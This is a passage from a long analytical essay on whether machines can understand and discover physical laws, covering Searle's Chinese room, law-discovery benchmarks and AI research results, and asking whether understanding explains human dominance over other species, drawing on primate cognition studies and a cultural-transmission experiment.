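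The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and symbols understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, as a processor is one part of a computer, so nobody should expect him to understand Chinese. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

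That response assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which defenders of the systems reply deny. If someone asked him in Chinese for a joke, he could tell a good one without getting it, so there seem to be two largely separate sets of abilities in one head. The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce a single word or part of a word. At one step a second, that would take a man more than 6,000 years. The amount of work involved is a good reason not to trust our first impression of what such a system would be like, though it doesn't prove that the system understands anything.

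According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because the room has no contact with the things they stand for. If engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, it could connect the symbol for a hamburger with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. This is true, but no nerve cell in a person's visual system knows that its signals come from the eyes. The person still understands what she sees, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the robot understands nothing.

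Searle may still have been right. But his argument puts no limit on what a computer can do, because he stipulated that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker.

### The dispute over language models

The argument has become more topical since language models began giving fluent answers in Chinese and many other languages. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) argues that ChatGPT understands no more than the room does. It can work out that "mat" is more likely than "aardvark" to complete "The cat sat on the…" without needing to know what a cat or a mat is.

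Menuge adds an argument about modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true. A model can learn this rule from examples, but it would have learned a fallacy the same way if its makers had trained it on fallacies. He concludes that the model is right only by accident. But an astronomer given forged observations would also reach false conclusions, and that doesn't make her right by accident when her observations are genuine.

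He also argues that a logic student who has followed the proof of modus ponens will never give it up, however many bad arguments she hears, while a model will abandon it if someone retrains it on bad arguments. This comparison is unfair because retraining changes the model's weights, which is more like brain surgery than hearing an argument. A better test would be to give the model the bad arguments in conversation and see whether it rejects modus ponens.

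Menuge says that these systems work purely with strings of characters. Anthropic's experiment with the Dallas question suggests that they do more than that, because something inside the model stood for Texas, which the prompt hadn't named. A follower of Searle can reply that this was just another symbol with no meaning for the model. If so, it is hard to see how any experiment on the inside of a model could settle the question.

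Some researchers therefore use a more practical test of whether a model can apply the concepts it explains. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the previous year, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. A person who explained the scheme that well would hardly ever make this mistake. This is good evidence that the model's understanding was patchy, but it concerns only one model, and a later one may pass the same test.

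Menuge's other example is a book whose index has the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader soon notices the joke and stops, but Menuge thinks a looping program can stop only if something outside it intervenes. He considers adding a second program to detect and stop probable loops, but doubts that this would amount to real awareness. He may be right, but the combined program would still get out of the loop. People can't always tell whether a program will run for ever either, as the five-state busy beaver shows.

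### The mind as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a claim about what machines can do. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first came out in 2022 and reached a second edition in 2025, they argue in outline:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. No mathematical model can capture the behaviour of such a system well enough to reproduce it.
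3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can equal human intelligence.

They use the term "complex system" for a system, such as a brain or a society, whose many parts change, along with the ways those parts affect one another. What happens also depends on the surroundings, which never repeat exactly. Records of how the system behaved are therefore a poor guide to what it will do next. The planets, by contrast, obey the same few equations year after year, so astronomers can calculate where they will be centuries from now.

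Many complex systems are also chaotic, which means tiny differences grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million. Nobody could measure a person's living brain precisely enough to predict what that person will say next month.

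Landgrebe and Smith are right that such predictions are out of reach, but a machine doesn't have to make them. To match a novelist, a computer would have to write novels as good as hers, not predict the words of her next one. Even an exact copy of her brain would soon diverge from the original without being any less intelligent. Similarly, a weather model can simulate realistic weather even if it can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next month.

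A machine can also do what a brain does without modelling a brain. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a grandmaster's nerve cells, and aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of anything. So although a computer runs mathematical models, they don't have to be models of the brain, and step 4 doesn't follow.

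Landgrebe and Smith answer that a system that learns from examples learns about the past, while human life keeps producing situations for which there are no examples. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) raised a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Its method depended on having the rules, and might fail in social life, where one has to infer the rules by watching. This is a serious difficulty for engineers, but people also have only the past to learn from, and they cope with new situations. To show that no program could do so, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify what people do in these cases and prove that it can't be computed, which the complexity of the brain doesn't prove.

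The first edition of their book, published about three months before ChatGPT came out, included a chapter on why machines will not master human language. They can reasonably say that writing fluently is not the same as mastering a language, and that machines still make mistakes in conversation that people would avoid. But many people would have expected their argument to rule out what language models now do every day, so it's hard to know what it does rule out.

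Their argument matters more for control than Searle's does, because if it were sound, there would be things people can do that computers never will. Even then, people might not stay in charge, since a machine could cause a lot of trouble without matching people at everything.

### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies arguments that machines can't match human intelligence by offering seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that biologists don't fully understand how a fertilised egg grows into an adult, so engineers can never build anything bigger than one. Another is that a machine might take up more space than a person but could never *truly* be large, in the sense in which people are "larger than life". A third combines Gödel's theorem with quantum mechanics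 and includes some impressive equations, but omits the remaining details as too technical.

The joke about the egg works well against Landgrebe and Smith, who also infer that we can't match something because we can't model it. The joke about true largeness applies to people who use Searle's argument to dismiss what computers can do, though Searle himself didn't use it that way. Treating Lucas and Penrose as if they had hidden behind equations is less fair, because they set out their reasoning in enough detail for others to find the weak steps. The parody also can't show that machines will ever match human intelligence, because people already knew how to build a machine bigger than a person, but in 2017 nobody knew how to build one as intelligent.

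## Can machines find and use physical laws?

A single machine that worked out an unfamiliar law and used it would refute the claim that only people can do so. Some researchers look for such a case by hiding a law in a simulated world and letting a machine search for it, and others give a machine a problem that nobody has solved. Both approaches face the difficulty that a machine can predict something very accurately without having found the law behind it.

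### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where each planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that could predict the positions of planets would also have learned Newton's law of gravity.

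Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. The network was a transformer, the type that most language models use. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a second task, which was to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law for this force is

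F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used something like this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples of forces to get the rest right. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the other 99% were poor.

They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law the network's predictions followed. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One of them was

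F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

This formula doesn't include distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same next to its sun as at the edge of the solar system. None of the five formulas resembled Newton's.

The formula search itself worked, recovering Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to a much simpler method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. But they had given this method the true masses, positions and velocities, and working out which quantities matter is a large part of discovering a law.

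The same study suggests how a network can predict so well and still miss the law. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game, until nearly all the moves they proposed were legal. When a network had to reconstruct the whole board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed for the next move. The orbit network may likewise have learned only what it needed for the next position, which would put it in the same situation as the Babylonians who predicted eclipses.

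The researchers also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that these 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor, although Newton's law is in physics textbooks. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now old.

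### What a network sees

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the failure was not a permanent limit of transformers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues first replaced these symbols with ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate errors in its own predictions.

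Then they varied how many earlier positions the network could see. When it could see 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. When it could see only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. One can see why from the usual way of calculating an orbit in small steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

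The first two terms alone would keep the planet moving in a straight line at a constant speed. A network given only two positions must therefore supply the last term, which comes from gravity. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because small errors in the data affected it less. Anyone who judged the two networks by predictions alone would have chosen the one that learned Kepler's geometry over the one that learned Newton's force.

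Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people still did much of the work. They limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics requires no more. The network never produced an equation, and they found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

### Experiments in altered worlds

Other systems write down equations. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes one that derives laws from raw data without prior knowledge of physics. According to Peking University, where the researchers work, the system searches for formulas that fit the results of an experiment, stores useful concepts and laws, and builds on them in later experiments. After 46 experiments, it had rediscovered basic laws of mechanics, including Newton's second law. However, its designers already knew those laws and supplied the experiments.

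Language models raise a different problem, because their training text includes Newton's laws and they can simply repeat them. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses altered laws. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four. The model chooses two masses and a distance, receives the resulting force, and repeats this until it is ready to submit a formula. In harder versions, it receives only data on how objects move and has to infer the force from that. The benchmark has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics.

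OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the right form of the law in 72.9% of tasks overall, but in only 29.9% of those that combined the most heavily altered laws with the most complex experiments. Even random noise of 0.0001 in the data reduced the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, by 13 to 15%. As Zheng and colleagues increased the noise, the model submitted wrong formulas more often, but its formulas fitted the data almost as well as before.

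Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, designed 22 simulated worlds with much stranger physics. One contains invisible matter, and in another, space itself pushes everything in one direction. The model can place particles anywhere, set them moving and choose when to measure them, in up to 16 rounds of experiments. It must then submit an explanation in words and a program that calculates how particles move. The model passes if the program accurately predicts the paths of new particles and a second language model, following marking instructions written by people, gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

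In one of these worlds, a particle at the centre exerts a force on another particle, and the strength of the force varies with time:

G(t) = G₀ cos(ωt + φ)

The force therefore changes from attraction to repulsion and back again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in four rounds:

1. It released particles from several places and noticed that their velocities rose and fell.
2. It repeated the experiment with much longer measurement times, to find the rhythm of the change.
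3. It concluded that the force itself depends on time, wrote down a law of that form and asked the software to fit the unknown constants.
4. It checked the fit and submitted the law, which was correct.

The same model failed on the same world in another run that differed only in the random numbers that influence what a model writes. This time it interpreted the first results as an ordinary force that weakens with distance, and it chose to measure at very short intervals, over which the cosine hardly changes. An error then prevented the software from fitting the constants. The model went on to measure at even shorter intervals, and after five rounds it confidently submitted the wrong law.

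In the successful run, a machine did what, according to the argument from physical law, only people can do. It chose the conditions of an experiment, noticed something odd, worked out a law it had not been told, and used the law to predict new cases. A defender of the argument can point out that people designed this tiny world, that the instructions warned the model to expect unfamiliar physics, and that forces that vary like a cosine are common in textbooks. These are good reasons not to compare the model with Newton, but they concern how difficult the discovery was and don't support the claim that machines can't discover laws at all.

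The failed run is more typical. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half when it had five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% with five. Both models did badly in worlds with a hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

### Good predictions from wrong laws

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants without reconsidering whether it had the right kind of law.

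Another of their examples shows that a model can predict well with the wrong law. Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, submitted Newton's inverse-square law for a world where the force weakens more slowly with distance than that law says. Its predictions for the test particles were almost perfect, but its explanation scored only 5 out of 10 because it had missed the one unusual feature of that world. The law would presumably fail for particles much further away. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores its system on forecasts under experimental conditions the system has never tried, which is one way to expose such mistakes.

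The same gap appears in problems taken from real science. *EurekaBench* (2026) compared seven AI agents with human scientists on problems such as how turbulence affects the power of a fusion reactor. The best agents predicted about as well as the scientists, although the paper is inconsistent about whether they did slightly better or slightly worse. They did much worse at drawing scientific insights from their findings, such as what the turbulence would do in a larger reactor.

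These findings support Deutsch's view that there is more to science than prediction. But the agents' scores for explanation were well above zero, so the findings don't show that machines can only predict.

### Guessing without criticising

Of the two steps in Deutsch's account of how knowledge grows, AI agents are fairly good at guessing but often bad at criticising.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and a set of chemistry problems. Some failures were ordinary programming mistakes. In others, the model made claims its own data didn't support, or considered too few possibilities. In about a quarter of the failures, it noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Wiemann and colleagues cite a broader study by Martiño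 Ríos-García and others, which found that agents in eight scientific fields ignored evidence in 68% of their runs and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a related weakness. Agents that had proposed several candidate laws often rejected a good one and chose a worse one.

People also ignore evidence against their favourite ideas, and science copes with this partly through records and critics. Yu and colleagues tried something similar for machines, using software that keeps a tree of every hypothesis a model has proposed and marks each experimental result as supporting a hypothesis, conflicting with it or neither. The software shows the model a summary of the tree as it works and makes it review the whole tree before submitting its answer. With this help, the error in the model's predicted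 paths on DiscoverPhysics fell by up to 94% compared with the best alternative method, and its accuracy on NewtonBench rose by up to a fifth.

The models had not changed, and a better filing system would not have given them the ability to criticise a hypothesis if they had completely lacked it. But people designed the filing system and decided that the model should check its beliefs against the evidence, so those people deserve some of the credit for the improvement.

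### Games with hidden rules

The law-discovery tests check only whether the machine finds the right law. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also requires the machine to use what it finds. It consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, and then reach the goal. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a machine that finishes some levels but needs far more actions than people do can still score close to zero.

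People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.50% in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. The same model got both September scores on the same day, so further training doesn't explain the gap.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and manages the record of the game so far. One screen can contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 coloured squares, so the record of a hundred moves can contain about 400,000. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, so the harness may have to cut or summarise the record. If it does this badly, the model may lose track of a rule it worked out fifty moves earlier.

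The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, and the 99.9% comes from a harness that uses methods OpenAI designed for managing the record. ARC Prize considers the lower figure the right one for comparing models because the Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions.

The higher figure is still relevant to what machines can do, because the harness is part of the machine. A physicist would also do worse without a notebook, and Deutsch counts pencil and paper as extensions of the mind. But people at OpenAI designed the harness, and the score doesn't show how much the model had practised on similar games. OpenAI described Astra as saturating the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

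Machines can clearly work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and anyone who concluded in March that they can't would have had to withdraw the claim six months later. This doesn't quite prove that the difference was one of degree, because OpenAI may have added something new to its model as well as more of what earlier models had.

### Research results of 2026

The people who build a game or a simulated world know its rules, so the answers are easy to check. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, so it matters who chose the problem and who checked the result.

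In February 2026, the physicist Alfredo Guevara and four co-authors, one of them representing OpenAI, released *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and an amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate the probability of a particular collision outcome. The standard argument implied that a certain family of amplitudes is always zero. The physicists realised that this argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, which produced very long formulas.

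According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased version of GPT-5.2 then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The physicists checked the formula against an established method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

People found the problem and checked the answer, while the machine guessed the formula. The formula follows from laws physicists already knew and is not a new law of nature. Experts can check the proof, but they can't repeat the 12-hour run, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much the model did without help.

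On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that another unreleased model had written. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of shapes. The conjecture, posed in the middle of the twentieth century, is a famous problem about the shapes that equations define. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims.

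OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. To check them, a mathematician who read one manuscript a day would need almost two years. Even if every proof is correct, the results show only that a machine can work out what follows from mathematical assumptions. Finding physical laws also requires observation.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, a case closer to natural science. Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the report is right, people had chosen the problem and done at least some of the work. To settle the dispute over credit, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude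 with what Claude added. Until then, the case is weak evidence that a machine can make a biological discovery on its own.

Sayash Kapoor's field of AI evaluation offers a cleaner comparison.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases prove little, but in this test it is clear that people chose the questions and experts in the subject checked the answers.

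### Who chose the problem?

In all these cases, people supplied the problem or at least the material it came from. Deutsch thinks this matters more than the results. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He argues that we know people are general intelligences from their histories, including which problems they chose and why. He says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", which he distinguishes from turning prompts into output.

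His objection amounts to this:

1. Understanding includes choosing which problems to work on.
2. In a test, the examiner chooses the problem.
3. So passing a test can't show that a machine understands.

Step 2 is true of nearly every test. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to an exception. It places a model in a simulated room with three balls and a decorative tile. Everything behaves normally in one version of the room, and the researchers changed one physical law in each of 14 others. A model exploring the room has to notice for itself what needs explaining, although the researchers still put the puzzle there.

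Step 1 is harder to accept. An engineer whose manager tells her to find out why a wing vibrates can still understand the answer. A machine that couldn't choose good problems would fall short of the best scientists, but it might still understand some things.

Deutsch may reply that the engineer chose her profession and could refuse the task, so even an assigned problem is connected to her own choices. That is a reason to call her a person, but it doesn't explain why her account of the vibration would be worse if she had never had a choice.

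Deutsch claims that existing machines lack understanding, a claim that could be refuted only if some result could count as evidence of understanding. Searle accepts something like the view that no result could, but Deutsch doesn't go so far. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the solution. Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence.

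His claim is therefore open to evidence, but Altman's example sets an extremely high standard. Physicists have been trying to reconcile gravity with quantum theory for about a century, and failing to do so doesn't show that a person lacks understanding. If a machine chose a small problem for good reasons and solved it, that should also count as some evidence of understanding.

A machine's explanation of how it reached an answer is also hard to rely on, because the explanation is itself more output. Anthropic's model, for example, gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers. People do this too. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality.

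With a machine, researchers can run experiments to test the stated reason for choosing a problem. Suppose a model's stated reason is that two published measurements disagree. Researchers can rerun the model many times from the same starting point, with the disagreement removed from its input. If it chooses the problem just as often, the stated reason was probably not the real one. If it usually chooses something else, that is evidence that the disagreement influenced its choice. A defender of Deutsch could still object that somebody built the model and started the run but, as with Samuel's argument about a machine's intentions, much the same could be said of people.

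## How humans came to control other species

Whatever the gap between people and machines, people are well ahead of every other animal and in charge of a good many of them. Someone who thinks that understanding keeps people in control can cite this as the one known case:

1. People control many other species, and no other species controls people.
2. Only people understand physical laws.
3. So people are in control because they understand physical laws.

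We can't yet conclude that understanding gave people control over other species, because people also have language, skilful hands and large groups that share knowledge, any of which could be the cause. Control doesn't require understanding either. Some ants protect aphids from predators and live on the sugary liquid the aphids produce, though nobody thinks the ants understand what aphids are. But ants have farmed the same few species for millions of years, while people keep bringing new ones under control. To find out whether understanding is the cause, we need to know whether only people have it and whether human power grew along with it.

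### Darwin's claim

In *The Descent of Man* (1871; partly reprinted in 2009 as *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*), Charles Darwin wrote that people are mentally far ahead of even the cleverest animals, but that the difference is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He supported this by looking for the beginnings of each human faculty in animals. To test for curiosity, he put a live snake in a paper bag and left it in a monkey cage at London Zoo. One monkey after another peeped into the bag and fled. He also argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape, which countless intermediate species fill, is wider than the gap between an ape and a person.

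*A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* finds two claims in Darwin's book. The first is that animal minds are continuous with human minds, and the second is that the human mind could not otherwise have evolved by natural selection. The second claim is doubtful. Birds can fly and lizards can't fly at all, yet birds evolved from flightless reptiles by small steps. Evolution can therefore produce a difference in kind between living species, provided the species in between have died out.

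*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that human minds look so different from those of other animals because all our closest relatives are extinct. If Neanderthals and earlier hominids were still alive, the difference might look more gradual.

### Unseen causes

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make the opposing case in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as which lever brings food. But they argue that only people explain what they see by causes they can't see, such as gravity, forces and other people's beliefs. They think ordinary people do this, not just scientists.

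Their best-known evidence on physics comes from a transparent tube with a piece of food inside and a hole halfway along. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, but food pushed over the hole drops into a cup and is lost. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave the tube to four capuchin monkeys in 1994. After about 90 attempts, only one had learned to push the food away from the hole. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole was on top and nothing could fall through it, that monkey still avoided the hole. Povinelli later tested seven chimpanzees. Three learned to avoid the trap as adults, and none of them treated the upturned trap differently. Three-year-old children solve the original problem after a few attempts.

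The upturned trap is a poor test, however, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave a similar tube to human adults, who also tended to avoid the upturned trap, although they presumably knew about gravity. Using a tool also made the task harder. In 2009 Amanda Seed and colleagues found that chimpanzees did much better when they moved the food with their fingers instead of a stick.

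Penn and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which two baboons and two people saw a set of 16 pictures, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another set of the same type. Both species learned to do this. When the experimenters cut the sets to two pictures, the people did as well as before, but the baboons could only guess when the two pictures were different. One explanation is that the baboons had been judging the amount of variety and had no concept of "same" or "different". A standard measure of variety, the entropy, is

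H = log₂ n

for n different pictures. It is 4 for sixteen different pictures, 1 for two different pictures and 0 when all the pictures are alike. A baboon that can easily tell 4 from 0 might have trouble telling 1 from 0. People treat a single difference as enough to make the set "different".

This is a good example of an animal passing a test without having the concept it is meant to test, though it concerns only two baboons. Penn and colleagues conclude from many such studies that there is positive evidence that animals lack these abilities, but the tube experiments can't support that conclusion. Seed and Tomasello (2010) describe primates' understanding of causes as controversial, whereas nearly everyone agrees that all primates perceive the same world of objects in space. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might do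 better with the early experiences that prepare children for this kind of thinking, and that nobody yet knows what those experiences are.

The two sides are also closer than the title *Darwin's mistake* implies. Penn and colleagues write of a difference in the "degree" to which human and animal brains can work like a system of symbols, and they concluded in their reply to critics that their view was closer to Darwin's than to those of many of their contemporaries. If they are right that people have an extra system for handling such relations, the difference counts as one in kind, because a monkey could not gain that system by having more of what it already has.

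### A scaled-up primate brain

If people had an extra system, one might expect the human brain to be unusual in some way. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has looked for a difference by counting neurons. She and Roberto Lent developed a method that dissolves brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float. A dye marks the nuclei that came from neurons, and the researchers count those in a few small samples and multiply to estimate the total.

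The average human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Both figures are rough estimates. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, whose averages for the cortex range from 10 billion to 21 billion, and within each study some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

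Neuron counts show that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of gorillas and orangutans and have about three times as many neurons. In rodents, by contrast, neurons get larger as brains do, so by Herculano-Houzel's calculations, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing more than 30 kilograms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates" except in its total number of neurons, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

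The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and may need so many because a trunk is hard to control. The rest of the brain, including the cortex, had only about 6 billion, so people could still owe their abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex. In the same year, however, researchers in Denmark and the Faroe Islands estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, which has no hands and has never built anything, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is uncertain.

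Neuron counts fit Darwin's view better than they fit the idea of a special human organ. They don't refute Deutsch, who thinks apes lack the right program rather than the right hardware, because two brains with the same number of neurons could have very different connections. They also don't explain when people became powerful. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had stone tools and no farms.

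### The same tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether people are cleverer than apes in general. If they are, even small children should beat apes at every kind of task. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to children aged two and a half, and to chimpanzees and orangutans. The chimpanzees were aged 3 to 21 and came from sanctuaries in Africa.

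Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, such as following food as it moved between hiding places, comparing quantities, and using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do. The average proportions of correct answers were:

| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
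| Children | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33–36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving physical things, but about twice as well on tasks involving other people. This comparison matters more than the percentages, which mean little because guessing would give the right answer a third or half of the time on some tasks and never on others.

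Herrmann and colleagues infer that the main human advantage at that age is an ability to learn from others, which children use to acquire their other advantages. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Penn and colleagues disagree, holding that the gap goes deeper than language and culture can explain. The results of the four physical tasks about causes support Penn and colleagues a little. The children did better than both kinds of ape on the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where food was hidden. The chimpanzees did better on the fourth, which required using a stick.

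An obvious weakness of the experiment is that a human tested both the toddlers and the chimpanzees, so only the toddlers were following the gaze of their own species. This might exaggerate the social gap, but it doesn't affect the finding that toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well with physical things.

### The wheel experiment

Learning from others could make a group powerful even if nobody in it understood much. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment testing whether this can happen. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes.

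According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, two things affect the speed. One is how far the weights are from the axle. Gravity has to make the wheel spin as well as move it forward, and a wheel with its weights far out is harder to spin. For a balanced wheel, the acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²)

where g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of the slope, m is the wheel's mass and r is the radius of the part that rolls on the track. I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to spin. Moving a weight twice as far from the axle makes its contribution to I four times as large, so the weights should be close in.

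The other factor is the position of the centre of mass. An unbalanced wheel gets a better start if its centre of mass is high when it sets off. But bringing all four weights in to the axle balances the wheel, so the fastest design is a compromise.

The researchers arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their results. Each of the four weights could be in 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels, but a whole chain could try only 25.

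The wheels got faster. On the final attempt, the first students in the chains averaged about 29 seconds, and the fifth students averaged about 25. The best possible time was about 23 seconds.

After each student's last attempt, the researchers showed the student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would win. Five pairs tested whether the student understood the effect of the weights' distance from the axle, and the other five the effect of the centre of mass. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth students averaged 4.5, so their understanding had not improved even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

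Derex and his colleagues then ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. This made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 got one about the centre of mass, only 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. Students whose theory covered just one of the two factors tended to understand that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels from which they could have learned about the other.

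The students' own thinking still deserves some of the credit. They didn't place the weights at random, and many of their wheels had the centre of mass high up and towards the front, where it helps. Hunches like these probably saved them from trying many bad wheels. The wheel was also easy to improve by trial and error, because it had only two important factors and every run gave an exact time. A kayak or a bow has many more factors, and its maker gets slower and vaguer feedback. That makes it harder to improve, but it also makes it harder to understand, and a village has many generations to work on it.

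### Can people copy what they don't understand?

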